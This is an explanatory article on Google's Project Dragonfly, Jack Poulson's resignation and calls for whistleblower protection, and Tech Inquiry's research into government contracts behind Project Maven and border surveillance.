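The most damaging dispute concerned 265.com, a Google-owned Chinese web directory. Dragonfly's engineers had used its visitors' searches to find banned websites. Google's rules tightly limited the analysis of people's searches and required the privacy staff to review such work, but they learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting in August 2018. They were "really pissed", according to a source quoted in The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

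The privacy staff confronted the executives in charge, and Google then barred the engineers from using the data. They had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead. People there search for different things, so the engineers could no longer tune the results properly for users in mainland China. Google moved several groups of engineers to projects for other markets, including India, Indonesia and Brazil. On 17 December, The Intercept reported that two sources considered work on Dragonfly effectively over.

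In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that employees had run their own investigation and found that work on code associated with the project was continuing. They counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February combined, according to Thalen's *Google reportedly still developing censored Dragonfly search engine*. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Censorship Lives*, Google called the speculation "wholly inaccurate" and said no work was happening. Colin McMillen, a former Google engineer, expected the company to try again in a year or two under another name.

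The counts fit a project that was winding down at least as well as one that was secretly continuing. They average about 16 changes a day in December and 7 a day over the next two months. Engineers also change code when they dismantle a system or move shared parts elsewhere, and nobody can tell from a count alone whether the changes were that kind of work or development. But employees who had already learned of Dragonfly from a newspaper had little reason to take Google's word that the project was winding down.

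Google's clearest statement came on 16 July 2019, when Karan Bhatia, its vice-president for public policy, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly." He was answering Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. BuzzFeed News reported that this was the first public use of the word "terminated", and that Bhatia did not explicitly rule out working on tools for China in future. The project had stalled by December 2018, but it is not known when between then and July 2019 Google decided to end it.

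### How much the resignation contributed

In a New York Times article in April 2019, Poulson wrote that Dragonfly had suffered only one major setback, which Google's privacy team had caused by "standing up to management". Criticism from the press and Pence and two rounds of congressional questioning had not achieved as much. Poulson also wrote that complaints from one ordinary engineer would not make a company act against its financial interests, and he called for legal protection for those who refuse or report such work.

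The timing supports this modesty. The privacy staff's dispute began in mid-August, around the time Poulson gave notice and a month before Poulson's first interview. The leak, the privacy team's discovery and the loss of the data could all have happened without Poulson. The anonymous people who gave The Intercept its documents contributed far more than Poulson did.

But Poulson's verdict understates the effect of publicity. The privacy staff's objections to Dragonfly failed in 2017, when they were made in secret, and succeeded in 2018, when the press, the Senate and much of Google's workforce were watching. The staff learned about the 265.com data only because of a news report. Two sources told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash appeared to have forced executives to shelve the project, at least in the short term, and Beaumont had feared that the disclosures might prevent a launch.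 The trade war, which was holding up approval from Beijing, also made the project easier to shelve.

Poulson helped sustain that publicity through September, when Google was still refusing to discuss the project. His contribution was probably small, since The Intercept had other stories to publish and senators from both parties had written to Pichai before the public had heard of Poulson.

The New York Times article calls the record of public shaming "mixed". In 2005 the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo published an open letter to Yahoo's chairman, Jerry Yang, about the company's role in the arrest of the journalist Shi Tao. Yahoo had given the police Shi's email account information and IP address. Two years later a House committee berated Yang while Shi was still in prison. By contrast, the American company Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling equipment in Xinjiang after the New York Times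 reported that the company's DNA analysers were aiding the surveillance of Uighurs.

According to Poulson, Google's executives had asked employees worried about the phone number interface where the demonstrable harm was. Shi's case is an example of such harm.

### Support from Republicans

In an undated profile that ACRE, the Action Center on Race and the Economy, republished, Poulson later called Dragonfly "a reasonably bipartisan issue", but one that Republicans cared about more than Democrats. The public record gives his remark some support. Cruz, Gardner, Hawley and Pence were all Republicans, though Hassan and Warner were Democrats and the senators' August letter was bipartisan.

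Poulson thought many people supported the criticism of Google because it "included a critique of China". It also helped that Poulson talked about human rights. In the December 2018 interview with Taghabon, Poulson advised tech workers to call something a human rights violation if they could, an ethical problem if not, and a political disagreement only as a last resort, because companies dismiss objections as the politics of a vocal minority.

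This support led to questions in the Senate and a public demand from the vice-president, which a protest over Maven would probably not have won from the same people. But Poulson lost some control over the argument. Cruz used Dragonfly to criticise the employees who had opposed Maven. *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office, shows that the hearing where Hawley got a Google executive to say "terminated" also covered YouTube and Google's content moderation. Neither Cruz's questions nor Pence's demand included Poulson's warning that American activists could be next.

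In the profile, Poulson recalled not criticising the United States at all. This is a simplification, since the Taghabon interview covers the surveillance of American labour organisers, but many supporters probably heard the message that way. Poulson was later invited to confidential meetings between technology chief executives and senior defence and intelligence officials, who wanted to hear from someone opposed to weapons work. Poulson doubted having had "any significant impact" on their opinions, but learned who attended such meetings and how they were connected.

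## Founding Tech Inquiry and changing its work

Most of Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from a leak, and by then those who objected could do little except organise, resign or talk to a journalist. Poulson founded Tech Inquiry in 2019 to tell tech workers more about what they were building. He told the Guardian that year that the goal was to give them "informed consent about when their work may lead to loss of life" or the suppression of human rights, as quoted in Tech Brew's *New report reveals details on controversial Pentagon surveillance project, and more*. Within about a year, though, Tech Inquiry's main product was a database of government contracts.

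### Protection for workers who object

In his New York Times article of April 2019, Poulson urged human rights groups to campaign for legal protection of whistleblowers and conscientious objectors, and of the organising that collective action requires. He proposed that civil society create a legal defence fund to encourage more people to disclose wrongdoing. He also wanted North American legislators to guarantee protections like those the European Union had recently passed, and ideally to support an instrument binding businesses to international human rights law.

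The argument for all this was that worker action at Google had been effective. According to The New York Times article, engineers known as the "Group of Nine" refused to build a security feature needed for an Air Force contract, which kept the company out of the contract and inspired the campaign against Maven. In November 2018, 20,000 employees walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment, and the company made concessions on forced arbitration, which keeps employees' complaints out of court. These are all examples of collective action, so they are better evidence for protecting organisers than for creating a fund for individual whistleblowers.

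Poulson also credited organising with Google's withdrawal from JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. A year later, Poulson took a more cynical view in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), Tech Inquiry's first large study. Poulson wrote that Google lacked the necessary certifications and was almost certain to lose to Amazon or Microsoft, so by withdrawing it was "limiting embarrassment from a loss". The principle may therefore have been a convenient excuse. But the engineers' refusal to build the security feature may have been one reason Google lacked the certifications, in which case organising still deserves some of the credit.

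Six years after Poulson asked for legal protection, Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that protections for AI whistleblowers were still unclear and often applied only if a company had broken a specific law. Such a rule would have done little for Poulson, whose resignation letter accused Google of breaking its own AI Principles. The possible breach of the Federal Trade Commission's order might have met that requirement, but it appeared in a footnote to the Senate letter.

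Support services have come closer to what Poulson proposed. Jones describes Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, which stores encrypted accounts of uneasy employees' concerns and connects people with similar complaints. Lawyers advise them for free, and they can then approach a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress as a group. This could be useful on a project as compartmentalised as Dragonfly. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal support, housing and mental health care, and SecureDrop lets anonymous sources reach journalists. AIWI offers confidential conversations and help finding free legal counsel.

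None of these services can stop an employer from firing someone who refuses an assignment. They also depend on workers already knowing enough about a project to be uneasy, and most Google employees did not know that much about Dragonfly before August 2018.

### The founders

Sources differ on when in 2019 Tech Inquiry began. Poulson's byline in The New York Times on 23 April already reads "founder of Tech Inquiry", but the profile that ACRE republished says Poulson formed the group with four others that summer. Most likely, Poulson was using the name before the group formed.

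Two of the four had left companies over military work. Laura Nolan had resigned from Google over Project Maven, the contract Poulson had kept quiet about. Liz O'Sullivan had left Clarifai, a small AI company, over its work on drone surveillance. Poulson told Maaser that both had played a major role in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Irene Knapp was another Google dissident and a privacy advocate. Shauna Gordon-McKeon, a technology consultant, developed open-source software to help online groups govern themselves.

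O'Sullivan later co-founded Arthur AI, which took a contract with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and had left Tech Inquiry's board by March 2023. Poulson disclosed this in *How Watchdogs are Silenced* (2023), which investigated other nonprofits' ties to surveillance companies. He reasoned that Tech Inquiry should apply the same standard to itself.

### From supporting workers to reading contracts

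Poulson told Maaser that Tech Inquiry was "about as Luddite as you could be" for its first year or so. Its members talked to journalists and tried to raise awareness of issues they knew from their own jobs. Poulson wrote in 2020 that they had wanted to avoid the common mistake of assuming that one changes things by "throwing up a website and writing software".

They then put up a website and wrote software, partly because of what Poulson had heard in meetings with senior officials after leaving Google. Poulson had pushed hard on human rights, but found the officials were much more concerned with keeping technology companies close to the military. Poulson also learned how many bodies existed to manage that relationship, such as the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of the intelligence agencies.

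The 2020 study drew on this experience to argue that the Pentagon appears to criticise American companies for helping authoritarian governments only as a way of demanding that they work for the Pentagon too. Poulson's main example was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had defended complying with authoritarian demands since 2006 but chaired the Defense Innovation Board. The example is awkward for the Pentagon, but contract data can't show why officials criticise one company and promote an executive from another.

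Poulson began sending FOIA requests about these relationships. The replies were slow and heavily redacted, and many requests produced nothing. Writing a good request also required some knowledge of the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's database of contracts. Poulson decided the database might be worth studying for its own sake.

The other reason was money. Poulson told Maaser that serious support for whistleblowers takes far more resources than Tech Inquiry had, but that the group could do investigative work with a small website and a lot of labour. I find this the most persuasive part of the explanation.

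 Lawyers and emergency housing need steady funding, and Tech Inquiry had almost none.

Poulson's experience building recommendation systems at Google also suited the work. The first question for the new database was which companies "contract like Palantir", a well-known supplier of data-analysis software to the military and police. The program that answers it starts with a huge, mostly empty table, *A*, which scores how often companies, agencies and words from contract descriptions occur together. It then looks for two much thinner tables, *X* and *Y*, whose product *XY*ᵀ approximates *A*. Each company's row in *X* is a list of 150 numbers, and companies whose lists point in nearly the same direction count as similar.

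For Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, the five nearest companies out of more than 130,000 were its parent and four other forensics firms. The results for Palantir were harder to judge because they were obscure contractors such as XFinion. Poulson claimed only that such lists provide leads. The study also describes some of the website's goals as "disturbingly similar" to those of a defunct site on which Palantir had analysed lobbying and procurement.

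The change of method had a drawback for the original goal. Procurement records normally appear after an agency has agreed to buy something, and the Pentagon's are delayed by 90 days. A worker who finds an employer in them learns about a sale, often long after the research that made it possible. Dragonfly would never have appeared in American procurement records, because no American agency was buying it.

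### Refusing corporate money

Tech Inquiry does not seek or accept money from corporations or from foundations linked to technology billionaires, such as the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. According to the profile republished by ACRE, its most common source of income in 2021 was individuals giving $50 a month. Everyone had worked unpaid until then, but Poulson said the group now had enough money for one part-time position, probably Poulson's own.

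The lack of money directly affected the research. Hosting a full copy of the procurement database online would have cost $500 a month, equal to the donations of ten typical supporters, so Poulson kept the full copy on a private computer and put selected parts on the website. Psst, by comparison, has five employees and gets some funding from a private technology foundation, a kind of donor Tech Inquiry would probably turn down.

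Tech Inquiry avoided money from billionaires, but Poulson said a client still tried to influence its work. UNI Global Union, an international labour federation affiliated with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), paid Tech Inquiry about $50,000 for a year-long study of government cloud computing contracts. It was the largest payment Tech Inquiry had received. In June 2022 the CWA reached an agreement with Microsoft over organising its workers. Tech Inquiry's study had concluded that Microsoft received significantly more government money than Amazon. Poulson wrote in *How Watchdogs are Silenced* that UNI then demanded that Tech Inquiry either remove all discussion of Microsoft or hide who had paid for the report. UNI publicly denied asking for the removal, and Poulson replied that hours of audio recordings supported his accusation.

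Replacing that contract for a year would have taken about 83 people giving $50 a month, so refusing the client's terms was risky. The dispute also illustrates a reservation about organising that Poulson had described to Maaser, which was that unions represent workers, whose interests can differ greatly from the public's. He still favoured unions, but wanted independent civil society groups to work alongside them.

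Poulson says he turned down one other offer, in which an existential risk nonprofit would have passed on money from Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency billionaire who founded Ethereum, and labelled it as the nonprofit's own donation.

### Finding Project Maven's subcontractors

Tech Inquiry's study of Project Maven illustrates the method. Google worked on Maven through ECS Federal, a contractor that hired technology companies to do parts of the work. In an interview for *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (Stewart, 2020), Poulson pointed out that the federal procurement records for the project did not mention Google.

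In 2020 Poulson tried to get around this by searching the descriptions of main contracts for product names such as "azure", Microsoft's cloud service, and checking the results by hand. He found 6,860 entries for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google. Only 443 of Microsoft's entries were for cloud computing. The search missed any subcontractor that the main contract's description left out.

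For *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (2021), Tech Inquiry added a second source, the payments to subcontractors published on the government's USASpending.gov website. The researcher could now work downwards from ECS Federal:

1. Find ECS Federal's main contracts for Maven, which had the codenames Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche.
2. List every company that received a subcontract under them.
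3. Merge different spellings of the same company and connect subsidiaries to their parents.
4. Read the subcontract descriptions together, since each may reveal a little about the whole project.

The three contracts involved 33 technology companies. Microsoft had the largest share, $31.6 million, for AI that analysed video and motion. Clarifai, O'Sullivan's former employer, was second with $25.2 million for work that included facial recognition. Amazon, IBM and Palantir were also involved. Google had left Maven after its employees protested, but much of the industry had carried on with little publicity.

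The connection between some of these companies and Maven is an inference. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*, summarising a Forbes report on Poulson's findings, notes that Microsoft's and Amazon's subcontracts did not mention the project, but other subcontracts under the same ECS Federal deals did. The inference is reasonable, but the contracts covered more than drone footage. Kubera, for example, paid for collecting publicly available information and analysing captured enemy material. A company's total therefore doesn't show how much it earned from work on drones.

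In *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, Poulson (2022) compared Tech Inquiry's findings with a later, independent report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general counted three Maven contracts with ECS Federal between September 2018 and February 2020, named Pavement, Kubera and Bronze. Tech Inquiry had published details of Pavement and Kubera about four months before the report, but had missed Bronze. The third contract it listed, Avalanche, began after the period the inspector general examined. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* also identifies ECS Federal as the project's primary support contractor since September 2017.

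The subcontractor data did not list Google, although the Pentagon had confirmed that the company worked under ECS Federal, so even the improved method could not have uncovered the contract that started the protests. The data did list Carahsoft, a reseller whose many suppliers include Google, for work on an object detection algorithm. Google's work may have been hidden under that entry, but the record doesn't prove it.

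About three years after the study, the Pentagon deleted the public entries for roughly $200 million of contracts, including Pavement, which was worth $142 million. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official justified the deletion by citing rules that exempt some contracts from publication, including on national security grounds. Tech Inquiry had kept copies and left them online.

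### Google's denial over the border

Through a FOIA request, Tech Inquiry obtained Thundercat Technology's plan of work for US Customs and Border Protection. Thundercat, which resells software to the government, planned to use Google Cloud's AI to process thermal images from surveillance towers made by Anduril, a defence technology company. The Intercept (2020) reported that in August of that year the agency had accepted a proposal to use Google's technology.

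Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google was "not working on any projects associated with immigration enforcement" at the border with Mexico. The Intercept quoted this assurance five years later, in *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025), when new contract documents showed that Google was central to a project to upgrade surveillance towers in Arizona. The article reported that Google's servers would host the software analysing the video, starting with 100 simultaneous streams.

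This time Google answered that it was "not on the contract". According to The Latin Times, Jim Kelly, an executive in the company's public sector division, said the agency might be buying Google's services through a reseller. He acknowledged that the agency was using the services, but compared them to off-the-shelf products such as a mobile network.

Kurian's statement could have been literally true in 2020. Thundercat's plan shows what a reseller intended to do with Google's product, but not that Google's staff worked on it or that anyone carried it out. Even if the statement was true, it was of little use to employees who wanted to know whether the border agency would use their work, which is the central question for informed consent.

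Poulson asked Maaser how a company can still be held to account if it can simply deny what a government document says. The only way Poulson named was for employees to leak internal communications. Contract research can show outsiders where to look, but in a case like this they still need a whistleblower.

### Tech Inquiry's current work

Tech Inquiry's database covered US federal contracts in 2020 and added Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 2021. Disruption Network Institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, an undated description of Poulson's research, describes the database as covering more than 30 countries allied with the United States.

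Poulson is also trying to combine the purchasing records of every American military installation, embassy and federal prison, and of the offices of agencies such as the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The project also includes the business and nonprofit connections of US ambassadors, leaked diplomatic cables and earlier investigative reporting. He has begun extending it to major weapons and international arms sales, partly to follow the rise of autonomous weapons.

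LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people and organisations, lists Poulson, Knapp and Alison Macrina, a librarian and activist, as Tech Inquiry's leadership and staff. It also lists The Signals Network as a donor. Poulson still runs the organisation as a volunteer, according to AIWI, while working as an independent journalist and writing the newsletter All-Source Intelligence.
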